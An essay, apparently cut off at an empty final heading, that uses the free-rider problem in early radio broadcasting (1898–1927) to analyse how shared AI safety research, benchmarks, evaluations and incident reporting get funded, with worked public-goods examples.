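# The free-rider problem in early broadcasting and what it suggests for funding shared AI safety work

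## Why nobody wanted to pay for a signal that everyone could receive

In the first decades of radio, a station broadcast one signal to every receiver within range and, unlike a newspaper or theatre, had no practical way to exclude people who hadn't paid. Economists call someone who benefits from a good without contributing to its cost a free rider. The free-rider problem is that such goods attract too little money, or none, because everyone can wait for somebody else to pay. Between 1898 and the late 1920s, engineers, manufacturers and governments suggested or tried many ways around it, including donations, scrambled signals, advertising and compulsory fees on receivers. People who pay for AI safety work now face a related problem, because a company that develops and publishes a method for detecting a dangerous ability in its AI model helps its competitors and the public as well as itself.

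### The objection of 1898

The free-rider objection predates broadcasting. In January 1898 the physicist Oliver Lodge lectured to the Physical Society in London on signalling with Hertzian waves, as radio waves were then called. Lodge thought they might be useful when someone wanted to "shout to the world", such as when sending political speeches to the newspapers. *Hertzian Telegraphy at the Physical Society*, a report on the lecture in the engineering weekly The Electrician, replied that "no one wants to pay for shouting to the world" if it is "impossible to prevent non-subscribers from benefitting gratuitously".

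That October, *Wireless Telegraphy*, an article in the same weekly, The Electrician, discussed a question that was puzzling investors, which was how the company that had bought Guglielmo Marconi's patents would ever earn a dividend on its £100,000 of capital. The article's answer was to serve ships, lighthouses and the coastal stations of Lloyd's, the insurance market, which all needed to exchange messages where no wire could run. Sending a message to everybody at once seemed useful only in rare cases, perhaps for press reports. Otherwise the spreading of the waves seemed to be a defect, and the article repeated a physicist's remark that the best device for focusing them was a conducting wire, meaning the ordinary telegraph.

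### Why tuning did not keep non-payers out

Marconi believed he could confine a signal to paying customers. In December 1899, the American magazine *Success* printed Garrett's interview with him, *Marconi and Wireless Telegraphy*. Garrett asked why other people's instruments could not pick up the messages. Marconi replied that a transmitter and a receiver had to be tuned to each other, so a news agency could send its news a hundred miles in every direction and "none but its subscribers can receive it".

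Tuning is real, but it does a different job. A circuit with a coil and a capacitor has a natural frequency, at which current swings back and forth most readily:

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

Here L is the self-induction of the coil and C is the capacity of the capacitor. When a wave of that frequency arrives, its small pushes add up, like well-timed pushes on a swing, and the current grows large enough to detect. Waves of other frequencies push out of step, so their pushes mostly cancel. Lodge had explained most of this in 1898, including that the transmitter needs a persistent vibration and that the operator changes its period by altering either the capacity or the self-induction. His receiver was nearly a copy of the transmitter without the spark gap.

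Tuning lets a listener choose between stations, but a station cannot use it to exclude anyone, because the parts that select the frequency are all in the listener's own receiver. Only the product of L and C matters, so a coil with twice the inductance and a capacitor with half the capacitance pick up the same station. The sender cannot keep the frequency secret either, since the wave has that frequency everywhere it reaches. Someone who has not subscribed can find the station by adjusting a coil until the signal comes in.

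According to White's *Financing Radio Broadcasting (1898-1927)*, Marconi vastly underestimated how easily others could intercept a transmission on any frequency. In 1910 Beach Thompson, president of the Federal Telegraph company, was still promising a news service that only receivers "tuned to our system" would pick up.

One early radio service sold news even though it could not exclude anyone from listening. From 1904 the Marconi company sent overnight bulletins to passenger ships, and the shipping lines paid for the right to print them in their onboard newspapers. Amateurs on shore could listen for free, but as White points out, they had to build a set, stay up late and read Morse code, and few did. The effort required to listen protected the company's revenue. Broadcasts of speech and music removed that protection around 1920, because anyone with a cheap receiver could enjoy them. By the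 end of 1922 the United States had more than 500 broadcasting stations, most of which sold no airtime and relied on their owners for funding.

### Rival and excludable goods

Two separate properties of a radio signal cause the trouble. Economists did not give them their present names until the 1950s.

A good is rival, as bread is, if one person's use leaves less of it for others. A broadcast is non-rival because an aerial takes so little energy from the wave that the neighbours hear no difference. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people who have not paid from using it, and non-excludable if doing so is impossible or very expensive. Cowen's *Public Goods* gives the example of a firework display, which may never take place, however much people would enjoy it, because they can watch from their own windows without paying.

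The two properties vary independently, which gives four kinds of good.

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private goods: a loaf of bread, a radio receiver | Club goods: a film in a cinema, a concert sent by telephone wire to subscribers |
| **Non-excludable** | Common resources: fish in the open sea | Public goods: national defence, an unscrambled radio programme |

A public good, in this sense, is both non-rival and non-excludable, regardless of who supplies it. Private companies can supply public goods, and many of the goods that governments supply are private.

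From 1893 the Telefon Hírmondó in Budapest sent news and entertainment down telephone lines to paying subscribers. Much the same programme would have been a public good over the air, but over a wire it was a club good, because the company could decide which houses to connect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* notes that technology and law can both change which category a good belongs to, and gives the example of radio, which was once non-excludable but in the digital age no longer has to be. The category also depends on whose use is in question, since stations interfere with each other and listeners do not. Kaempffert (1922), in *Who Will Pay for Broadcasting?*, described neighbouring stations that all had to transmit on the same prescribed wavelength and schedule their programmes so that they did not collide.

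A spillover is a benefit that reaches people who didn't pay for it. If a few households pool their money to fund a radio programme, everyone else in range with a receiver can listen for free. All public goods produce spillovers, but many spillovers come from private goods. For example, a beekeeper sells honey, a private good, and the bees also pollinate the orchard next door.

### How much of a public good is worth paying for

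Paul Samuelson, an American economist, worked out in 1954 how much of a non-rival good a society should provide. For an ordinary good the rule is familiar: someone should go on buying bread until the last loaf is worth to that person just what it costs to make. Each loaf has one eater, so only one person's benefit counts. An extra hour of broadcasting reaches everybody at once, and its value is therefore the sum of what it is worth to each listener. Provision should rise to the point where that sum equals the cost of the last unit:

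MB₁(Q) + MB₂(Q) + … + MBₙ(Q) = MC(Q)

Q is the quantity provided, which is the same for all n people. MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, or what one more unit is worth to them, and MC is the marginal cost, or what one more unit costs to produce. The rule follows from finding the quantity at which total benefit exceeds total cost by the most. Below that quantity, another unit adds more benefit than cost, and above it, another unit adds more cost than benefit.

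Samuelson's original condition adds up marginal rates of substitution rather than dollars. Each person's rate is the amount of some private good they would give up for a little more of the public one. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's papers on the subject, points out that this summing was not wholly new in 1954, since earlier writers on public finance had also arrived at it. The condition alone determines how much of the public good to provide, but not who should pay for it. Because it can hold under many different distributions of income, Samuelson added an explicit ethical ranking of the possible outcomes.

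### One station and 100,000 households

Kaempffert put the cost of running a station in 1922 at $2,000 to $10,000 a month. Suppose a station costs $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year, and 100,000 households can receive it, each valuing a year of its programmes at $2. The total benefit is $200,000, which exceeds the cost by $140,000, so the station is worth having. Each household's equal share of the cost would be 60 cents a year.

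Now suppose the station asks for the 60 cents and has no means of cutting off a household that refuses. One household's position looks like this:

| | Enough others pay, and the station runs | Too few others pay, and it closes |
|---|---|---|
| **The household pays** | gains $1.40 | loses $0.60 |
| **The household does not pay** | gains $2.00 | gains nothing |

In both columns the household is 60 cents better off keeping its money. The same is true for every other household, but if they all keep their money, the station closes and each loses the $1.40 it could have had. Paying is the better choice only when the fund is short by exactly one household's 60 cents, because that payment then decides whether the station runs. This can easily happen when two neighbours share a cost, but among 100,000 households the chance is usually too small to affect anyone's decision.

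The station could still broadcast if only some listeners paid. If 30,000 enthusiasts each gave the full $2 that the programmes were worth to them, the station would have its $60,000 and the other 70,000 households would listen free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats this as one form of the problem, in which some people produce the good, others ride free, and there is usually less of the good than there should be. In the other form, nobody produces the good, so nobody can ride free.

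The same station can illustrate Samuelson's condition. Suppose that a second evening of programmes each week would cost another $20,000 a year and be worth 50 cents to each household. Its total value to all households would be $50,000, so it is worth adding. If a third evening cost the same but were worth only 15 cents to each household, its total value would be $15,000, and the station should stop at two. The enthusiasts have already given all that the first evening was worth to them, and they would give at most $15,000 for the second, because that is all it is worth to them. The station therefore can't fund the second evening, even though it is worth more to all the households together than it costs.

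This describes real people only partly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on public goods describes a standard laboratory version, in which each of ten students might get €10 and choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all ten put in everything, each leaves with €20. A student who keeps the €10 while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. If students were purely self-interested, the pot would stay empty, but the total is typically between 40% and 60% of the maximum. It then falls as the group repeats the game, though never to zero. People are therefore a good deal more generous than the table above allows for, but a broadcaster has to raise money every year, so the decline matters at least as much as the initial generosity.

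Asking people what the station is worth to them does not solve the problem either. Households have a reason to understate its value if their bill depends on the answer, and those who want more programmes can overstate it freely if the bill does not. According to Hammond, Samuelson argued in his 1954 paper that a best outcome exists but is hard to find, because neither a market nor voluntary taxation will make people reveal their true valuations.

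Economists have since designed schemes in which each person does best by being honest. In one, the Groves-Clarke mechanism, everyone states their net gain from the good and then receives a side payment equal to the sum of everybody else's stated gains. This works in theory, but if each household in the station example above truthfully reported $1.40, each would be due about $140,000, and the side payments would total roughly $14 billion for a station that costs $60,000. Other versions avoid these payouts but waste resources in different ways.

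### Two questions: raising the money and keeping the signal open

If the station could limit its signal to subscribers, its money troubles might well be over. But the signal would still be non-rival, so a subscription could shut out people the station could serve at no extra cost. Suppose 60,000 households value the programmes at $3.20 a year and the other 40,000 at 20 cents, so that the total benefit is $200,000, as before. A $1 subscription raises $60,000 from the first group but excludes the second, which loses $8,000 worth of enjoyment while the station saves nothing. A 20-cent subscription would include everyone but raise only $20,000, so no single price can both cover the station's costs and include everyone.

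We can therefore judge any way of paying for broadcasting by how it raises the money and whether it turns away people the station could serve at no extra cost.

Economists argued over how these questions were related in the late 1950s and 1960s, when American regulators were considering whether to permit subscription television. Minasian (1963), in *The Case of a Pure Public Good*, quotes Samuelson's view that a descrambler makes exclusion possible but does not make a broadcast an ordinary private good. The cost of one more family tuning in is "literally zero", so on this view there is no reason to exclude a family that would enjoy the programme. Minasian answered that this reasoning assumes the programme has already been made. By the same test, a channel that transmitted only a constant beep would be an ideal use of resources, provided that tuning in was free. Somebody must first decide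 which programmes deserve studios, performers and a share of the airwaves, and what people will pay is evidence for making that decision.

Samuelson replied in 1964 that Minasian had badly misread his argument, in which he had expressed no opinion on whether subscription television was a good idea. Hammond largely agrees that Minasian misread it, and adds that the two men disagreed less than they seemed to, since neither thought the theory of public goods could determine which institution should pay for what. Their points are compatible because Samuelson's concerns who should have access to a programme that already exists, while Minasian's concerns which programmes get made.

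In the example, the subscription wastes $8,000 of possible benefit, while having no station wastes $140,000, so a working lock would be far better than no station. That could change if there were more households in the low-value group, or a cheaper way of raising money elsewhere. A station that could charge every household exactly what the programmes were worth to it would avoid the waste. The economist James Buchanan made this point in 1967, and Samuelson replied that such a seller "does not exist on land or sea", because buyers have every reason to hide what they would pay.

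Broadcasters' funding methods differed in who paid and whether people who didn't pay could listen. Radio manufacturers that ran stations at their own expense let anyone listen for as long as the expense suited them. Advertising also kept the signal open to everyone, with the money coming from firms that wanted an audience. A licence fee raised the money from listeners and excluded, at least in law, any household that would not pay.

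### Chronology, 1898–1927

The American dates up to 1925 follow White.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1898 | The Electrician prints its objection to "shouting to the world" |
| December 1899 | Marconi claims that tuning will keep out non-subscribers |
| 1904 | The Marconi company begins selling overnight news to passenger ships |
| January 1905 | The US Navy begins daily time signals by radio, free to anyone with a receiver |
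| 24 December 1906 | Reginald Fessenden makes an experimental broadcast of sound |
| Early 1913 | The Navy's high-powered station at Arlington, Virginia, opens |
| 1919 | The US government lets civilian stations return to the air after the First World War |
| February 1922 | The telephone company AT&T announces "toll broadcasting", the sale of airtime |
| March–April 1922 | Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover's first national radio conference meets |
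| 28 August 1922 | AT&T's New York station WEAF carries its first paid programme |
| October 1922 | British radio manufacturers form the British Broadcasting Company |
| Early 1923 | AT&T offers patent licences to the stations it accuses of infringement |
| 1923–1924 | Australia tries receivers sealed to a single station, then gives them up |
| 1924 | AT&T settles its patent suit against the New York station WHN, and other stations take licences that let them sell airtime |
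| 6 October 1924 | *The Eveready Hour* begins weekly sponsored broadcasts over AT&T's network |
| March 1925 | *Radio Broadcast* magazine gives its $500 prize to a plan for an annual tax on the valves and crystals in receivers |
| Mid-1925 | A committee of General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America finds no way to keep their stations going without advertising |
| November 1926 | The National Broadcasting Company starts its network, after AT&T's withdrawal from broadcasting |
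| 1 January 1927 | The British Broadcasting Corporation, a public body, replaces the British Broadcasting Company |

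## Which AI safety goods are shared, and how far they resemble a radio signal

Only some of what AI safety work produces resembles a radio broadcast. Shared AI safety goods are the research, evaluations and testing infrastructure that benefit people who did not fund them. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. Both frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) and third-party evaluators (organisations outside those companies) run them. The table sorts six goods by the two properties that made radio hard to fund.

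| Good | Rival? | Can anyone keep non-payers out? | Who benefits | Who could free ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | Not after publication | All developers, their users and the public | Developers that apply results they did not fund |
| Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) | No, but exposure wears them out | Not once the questions are public | Developers, customers, regulators and researchers | Anyone who relies on the scores and leaves others to pay for new questions |
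| Open-source testing tools | No, though the maintainers' time is | No | Developers, evaluators and universities | Firms that use the tools and contribute neither code nor money |
| Secure evaluation facilities | Yes, when busy | Yes | The evaluators and developers admitted, and the public indirectly | Outsiders who gain from the testing |
| Incident reports | No | Only if they stay within a closed group | Other developers, users and regulators | Developers that read others' reports and withhold their own |
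| Audit of one company's model | Yes | Yes | The company, its customers and people the model might harm | Customers and the public |

Published research is the closest match to an unscrambled radio programme. A developer can keep rivals from using a method only by keeping it secret, which also stops outsiders from checking the work. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that private firms invest less in inventions than society would prefer, because others can copy the ideas. *Position* (2025), a proposal to make frontier developers release small "analog" versions of their models for outside study, applies this argument to AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research consists mostly of intangible assets such as algorithms, which spill over to others more often than other assets do. It infers from this, and from the large upfront fixed costs of such work,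 that exploratory safety research probably gets too little money. The inference is reasonable but does not rest on a measurement of the funding gap.

Open-source tools are similar to a radio signal, except that somebody has to fix bugs and answer questions. An hour spent helping one user isn't available for another, so a free tool can have thousands of users and still lose its only maintainer.

An incident report takes little money to write. The main drawback is that publishing it may bring lawsuits or show attackers a weakness, while the benefit goes largely to other developers, which can then avoid the same mistake. Each developer would do best by reading everybody else's reports and publishing none. Competing aircraft manufacturers do pool their accident data, however, so the problem has a solution in at least one industry.

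A secure evaluation facility lets outsiders test a model without being able to copy its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The facility's operator decides who can use it, and its computers and staff can handle only a limited number of projects at once. It is therefore a club good until it is full, after which one evaluator's session displaces another's.

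An audit of one company's model is mostly a private good. Auditors who spend a month on one model cannot spend that month on another, and the company decides whether to give them access. The audit also has a spillover benefit for people the model might otherwise have harmed. If the auditors publish their methods, those methods become a public good.

### Why firms would pay for too few good benchmarks

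A radio programme sounds the same however many people tune in, but a benchmark loses value as its questions spread. Once the questions appear in a model's training data, the model may score well only because it has memorised the answers. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because a question that every leading model can answer no longer helps to rank them.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, built a formal model of this decay. The public cannot observe a model's true quality, q, and sees only its score, s:

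s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is systematic bias, such as the inflation caused by leaked questions, and ε is random error. B is the benchmark's validity, and the higher it is, the less random error affects the score. A question adds most to validity when it is near the limit of what the best models can do. As that limit rises, someone has to keep paying for harder questions.

Applied to investment in a benchmark, I, Samuelson's condition becomes:

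V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

V′(B) is the value of a little more validity to all the beneficiaries together, ∂B/∂I is the validity that a little more investment buys, and C′(I) is the marginal cost. But a private producer receives only a fraction of the value to society, which Esposito and Zhang write as α and call the appropriability parameter. The producer therefore stops investing at the point where

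α · V′(B) · ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

If α were 1, the two conditions would be identical. Anything lower makes the producer stop too soon.

Suppose that successive batches of hard questions are worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 to society and cost 1, 2, 3 and 5 to write. Society should pay for the first three, since the fourth costs more than it is worth. To a producer with an α of 0.2, the batches are worth 2, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8. It therefore pays for only the first, and society loses the net gain of 9 from the second and third. One household in the earlier radio example received 0.00001 of the total benefit, so its incentive to pay was far weaker.

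The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that α is below 1. That assumption is easy to accept for a public benchmark, because regulators, researchers and corporate buyers all use the scores without paying the producer. The size of the shortfall depends on the real value of α, which Esposito and Zhang list among the unanswered questions. With an α of 0.9, the producer in the example would pay for all three worthwhile batches. They also point out that developers have a reason to fund benchmarks that make their own models look good, so the shortage is of valid, independent tests rather than of tests in general. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which takes its public-goods approach from the economics of information security, describes a related danger that feedback loops will undermine evaluations once companies use the results to compete.

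There is some evidence of a wider shortage. In May 2026 researchers, company staff and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research, with more than 100 people from 13 countries contributing to the exercise. They concluded that investment in AI capabilities continued to outpace safety efforts, and called for faster growth in public and private funding for safety. The free-rider argument would lead us to expect this gap, since a developer can sell a more capable model but cannot charge its rivals for research it has published. But the gap doesn't prove that safety is underfunded, because safety spending could meet Samuelson's condition well before the two budgets are equal.

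### Five developers and one test suite

Radio had millions of listeners, each with a little to gain. A safety test may have only a handful of large companies as direct users, which would make the free-rider problem considerably different.

Suppose a shared test suite costs 10 to build and is worth 4 to each of five developers. The total benefit is 20, so the suite is worth building, but no developer will spend 10 to gain 4. Several of them could share the cost:

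| Developers sharing the cost | Each one pays | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | (none left) |

Three is the smallest number that can build the suite and come out ahead. If exactly three agree to pay, none has a reason to leave, because the other two would abandon the project and the one that left would lose its gain of 0.67. An agreement among all five is less stable because any one of them can leave and gain 4 instead of 2, as long as the others carry on. The five may therefore spend a long time arguing over which two get the suite without paying.

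Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) calls this an intermediate group, in which no member gains enough to provide the good alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing. Olson thought theory could not predict whether such a group would succeed. The 100,000 households in the radio example would be what he called a latent group, one so large that nobody notices a missing contribution. Its self-interested members will pay only if they are compelled to or get a separate benefit that non-payers don't. David Hume had seen the difference by 1740. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people would each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

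Now suppose the suite is worth 12 to one developer, perhaps because it has the most customers to lose, and still worth 4 to each of the others. The first developer builds the suite alone and gains 2, while the other four gain 4 each and pay nothing. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost.

Even a privileged group can fail to provide a shared good for a while. If two developers each valued the suite at 12, each would gain 12 by waiting for the other and only 2 by building it, so both might wait. Olson thought it unlikely that everyone would keep making this mistake forever. A more lasting weakness is that the builder has only its own needs to consider. It won't add a module that costs 3 and is worth 2 to each of the five developers, even though the total benefit would be 10.

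These sums include only the developers. If the suite also prevents accidents that would have hurt millions of people, those people are a latent group as large as a radio audience. Even if the developers agreed on the amount of testing that suits them best, it could still be far too little for everyone else.

### Safety work that helps rivals, and safety work that nobody uses

Safety work often gives its owner an advantage over competitors, whereas enjoying a radio concert gave a household no advantage over its neighbours. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) notes that some safety measures also advance capabilities, and that others need advanced capabilities to work. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A developer then has a commercial reason to pay for the technique,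 which eases the funding problem, but also to keep it from competitors, which means that fewer people benefit.

Openness can also do harm. Excluding a radio listener was a waste, because the station could have served that listener at no extra cost. But as Blomquist and colleagues point out, sharing safety advances can conflict with limiting the spread of capabilities that have security or military uses. A funder might reasonably insist on open publication of a method for monitoring AI models, but object to it for a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

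Shared safety work differs most from a radio signal when nobody uses it. A household that ignored an excellent programme harmed nobody else, but a developer that ignores an excellent safety method may harm people who have never used its product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not reflected in the cost of developing the product.

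Developers may not use a safety method even when it is freely available. Suppose a published method costs a developer 3 in extra computing and slower answers, saves it 2 in complaints and lawsuits, and spares outsiders harm worth 10. Society would gain 9 if the developer used the method, but the developer would lose 1, so it doesn't. Something like this may already be happening. The participants in Singapore judged that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods, in which case another research grant would have done little to help.

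### Goods that depend on the best effort, and goods that depend on the weakest

How much damage one careless developer can do depends on how everyone's efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer examined this in 1983, and Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates it with the defence of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of all the builders, their efforts add up, as the households' payments did in the radio example. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the defence is a best-effort good, which Hirshleifer called "best shot". If each builder is responsible for one stretch of a single wall and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point, the defence is a weakest-link good. For efforts x₁ to xₙ, the three cases are:

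- Total effort: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Best effort: max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Weakest link: min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose three developers, each considering only its own costs and benefits, would be willing to put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9. With a best-effort good, the third supplies 9 and the other two can stop work and use the result. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets 2, and the second and third developers cut back to that level because they gain nothing by doing more. In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of a best-effort good, and the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of a weakest-link good.

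Much safety research is close to a best-effort good, because everyone can adopt a single method that works, and several that fail can't replace it. The research group AI Impacts (2016), using categories from Scott Barrett's work on global public goods, put the technical problems of making superintelligent AI safe in this class, alongside defending the Earth from asteroids. It classed restraint among competing governments separately, as something all of them must practise and which is harder to secure. Preventing misuse looks more like a weakest-link good, because if four developers stop their models from helping with cyberattacks and a fifth does not, attackers will use the fifth.

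In theory, free riding should be worst for best-effort goods and mildest for weakest-link goods. Someone who gives less to a weakest-link good lowers its level for everybody, themselves included, so they cannot rely on others to make up the difference. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this pattern in experiments where people contributed in turn.

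Varian shows that when costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is expensive. An AI industry with twenty frontier developers could therefore be less safe than one with five, even if none of them were free riding. Paying the most capable research group to do more makes sense for a best-effort good, but it doesn't make the least careful developer more careful, which is what a weakest-link good requires. For weakest-link goods, Varian finds that a legal standard of care can lead every party to make the right effort, provided that those who fall below it have to pay for the resulting failures.

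### Is free riding the main obstacle?

A shortage of skilled people, rather than free riding, may be holding safety work back. Esposito and Zhang, who argue that benchmarks are public goods, also say that writing the hardest questions takes years of professional experience, which money alone cannot speed up. They examined data on more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through a platform called micro1. These professionals typically earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This is good evidence that the skill is scarce, but it doesn't show how many more people would acquire it if the high pay lasted.

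Evaluators also need access to the models, which a grant cannot buy if the developer refuses. According to Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, testing whether a model would help a novice engineer a dangerous pathogen could require questions from subject experts, classified data, and repeated attempts to get past that model's safeguards. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats control over computing power, data, funding and model access as a condition of independent testing, and uses Kenya's part in an international exercise to test AI agents as an example. Kenya had access through the exercise, and the public record doesn't show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

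Developers also have a commercial reason to care about safety, since accidents drive away customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work.

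Developers might even slow down together out of self-interest. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-maximising firms would slow down together without government intervention. In its model, danger grows as the leading firm's capabilities move further ahead of what safety research can handle. Even if safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities possibly can, the firms still race under some conditions. Their own stake in safety helps them cooperate, but they cannot always rely on each other to act on it.

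But free riding lies behind much of what these objections describe. An employer that pays to train an evaluator may lose that skill to a competitor. Thurnherr and colleagues think that public and private bodies can build up expertise over time if they have enough resources. If so, the current shortage is partly a result of past underinvestment. A developer that opens its model to outsiders takes on the security risk but receives only part of the benefit. *Position* treats withholding models as a case of Arrow's underinvestment, and says that releasing a small analog would take one extra run of distillation, the process of training a small model to imitate a large one. Tsoy's supplier also invests too little because others receive part of the value.

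This reply is more convincing over ten years than over one. If the number of qualified evaluators is more or less fixed until next year, doubling the budget will mostly raise their pay. Even so, free riding explains well why research, open-source tools and benchmarks are scarce, since many organisations could produce them if somebody paid. It explains less about secure facilities and audits, because their providers can already charge for them, and outside money can't make up for a developer's refusal to let evaluators in.

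## Set makers, AI developers and donors who pay voluntarily

Most of the first organisations to pay for radio programmes were companies that wanted to sell radios. A free concert gave people a reason to buy a receiver, so a manufacturer could count its station as a selling expense, as Westinghouse did with KDKA in Pittsburgh. Department stores and newspapers opened stations for the publicity. Hamburger's, a Los Angeles department store, used its station to promote both the store and its radio equipment.

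Like set makers, AI developers have a commercial reason to pay for safety research, since customers are more likely to buy a model they can trust. Donors pay for some of the rest. Neither arrangement needs a tax or a way to exclude people who don't pay, but both depend on funders remaining willing to pay.

### What a station was worth to a set maker

*On the Crest of the Radio Wave*, a Popular Science Monthly column (Binns, 1922), put the cost of a typical station at $4,000 a month. One corporation was spending $288,000 a year (roughly $5.5 million today), enough for six such stations. Profits on receivers covered these costs, partly because the performers worked for nothing. White describes entertainers as caught up in the excitement of the new invention. Music publishers, however, were asking stations for royalties by February 1922.

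Kaempffert asked whether a manufacturer would go on paying to amuse its former customers, "as well as the customers of his competitors," once it had sold all the sets its territory would absorb. The manufacturer would have run out of new buyers, and its broadcasts would also serve people who bought from its competitors. The earlier example of a station that costs $60,000 a year and reaches 100,000 households can show how these two problems interact.

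Suppose that it is the only station in range, so nobody would buy a set without it, and that each set earns its maker $10. At first 20,000 households buy a set each year. After five years every household has one, and if sets last ten years, about 10,000 a year need replacing. The maker's annual profit in the area, before paying for the station, is then:

| | While households are buying their first set | Once every household has one |
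|---|---|---|
| **The maker has 30% of sales** | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| **The maker has all the sales** | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The maker with 30% of sales just breaks even at first and later loses $30,000 a year. It therefore has the most reason to close the station when the audience is largest and the programmes are doing the most good. A maker with no competitors would keep the station open throughout. If a rival opened a second station nearby, the first maker would have even less reason to keep its own open, because people would buy sets to hear the rival's programmes and it could save $60,000 by closing.

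This kind of funding therefore lasts longer under a monopoly. H. P. Davis of Westinghouse argued in November 1922 that broadcasting was "inherently monopolistic" and should belong to two or three established companies under federal control. Westinghouse would presumably have been one of them, so the argument served the company's interests, but the arithmetic supports part of it.

Kaempffert thought a manufacturer might not dare to close its station, because it had sold people sets on the understanding that there would be something to hear, and closing would damage its reputation for honest dealing. He thought department stores and newspapers might have more right to close theirs. Reputation matters most to a company that expects to sell something else to the same people, and a set maker has fewer such sales to protect once most buyers own a set.

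### The manufacturers' levy and the committee of 1925

An obvious remedy was for the manufacturers to share the cost. In 1922 the radio section of an electrical manufacturers' association, which had about twenty members, considered charging its members a levy in proportion to their radio equipment sales. The money would maintain as many stations as the country needed. Members would put the association's seal on their products so buyers could recognise the companies that had paid.

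To raise $60,000 from 10,000 sales a year, the levy would have to be $6 a set. If companies with half the sales refused to join, it would rise to $12, which is more than the $10 profit in the example. Kaempffert expected members to pass the levy on to their customers. A set with the seal would then cost $12 more than an equally good one without it, and both would receive the same programmes. The seal therefore moved the free-rider problem from manufacturers to buyers. Kaempffert admitted that it "remains to be seen" whether a sense of fair play would make the public avoid the cheaper sets. The American plan relied on goodwill, whereas the British royalty on sets, introduced the same year, had the government's licensing power behind it.

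The plan also raised the question of who would control the stations. Kaempffert thought that programmes would reflect public taste better if many companies chose them together, and that replacing several competing stations with a single shared one would reduce interference. But critics noticed that the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which sold sets made by General Electric and Westinghouse, would dominate both the contributors and the smaller number of stations. White writes that this created the prospect of an RCA monopoly in programmes as well as manufacturing, and that the plan proved unpopular and impractical.

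Meanwhile programmes were becoming more expensive. *Selling Radio* (Smulyan, 1994), a history of how American broadcasting became commercial, explains that listeners wanted national programmes with professional performers. Stations could share such programmes only by renting long-distance wires, and the rent was so high that broadcasting itself, as well as receiver sales, now had to make money.

General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA had as much to gain from good programmes as anyone in the country. In mid-1925 a committee of the three companies looked for a means of keeping their stations going without advertising and concluded that "there is no way". When RCA announced the National Broadcasting Company in 1926, it still explained in its newspaper advertisement that, as the largest distributor of radio sets, it had a selfish interest in good broadcasting. That interest was probably genuine,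 but it was no longer enough to fund the stations.

### How far a developer's own interest goes

A developer's in-house safety team is much like a set maker's station. The company pays for the work because it helps sell a product, and outsiders benefit too when the team publishes its methods. The developer may also gain a good reputation with regulators and recruit researchers more easily.

Kaempffert's first worry is less serious for AI. Customers pay for models by the month or by the amount they use, so the market never reaches a point where everyone has bought one and the developer can stop caring. Each new model also needs new tests. His second worry, about amusing a competitor's customers, applies fully to published research. A developer that wants to help only its own customers can keep its findings secret, whereas a radio station could not limit its broadcasts to its own customers.

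Safety research often needs the same chips that an AI developer uses to train new models and serve its customers. Set makers did not face this conflict, because a concert used up none of the machinery that made radios. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible, and Fortune magazine reported that the team had never received the promised amount.

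Even a company that kept such a pledge would be giving a shrinking share of its compute. If its compute doubled every year, 20% of the original stock would be only 1.25% of the total after four years. A pledge of a fixed share avoids this problem. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

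### What extra safety compute costs

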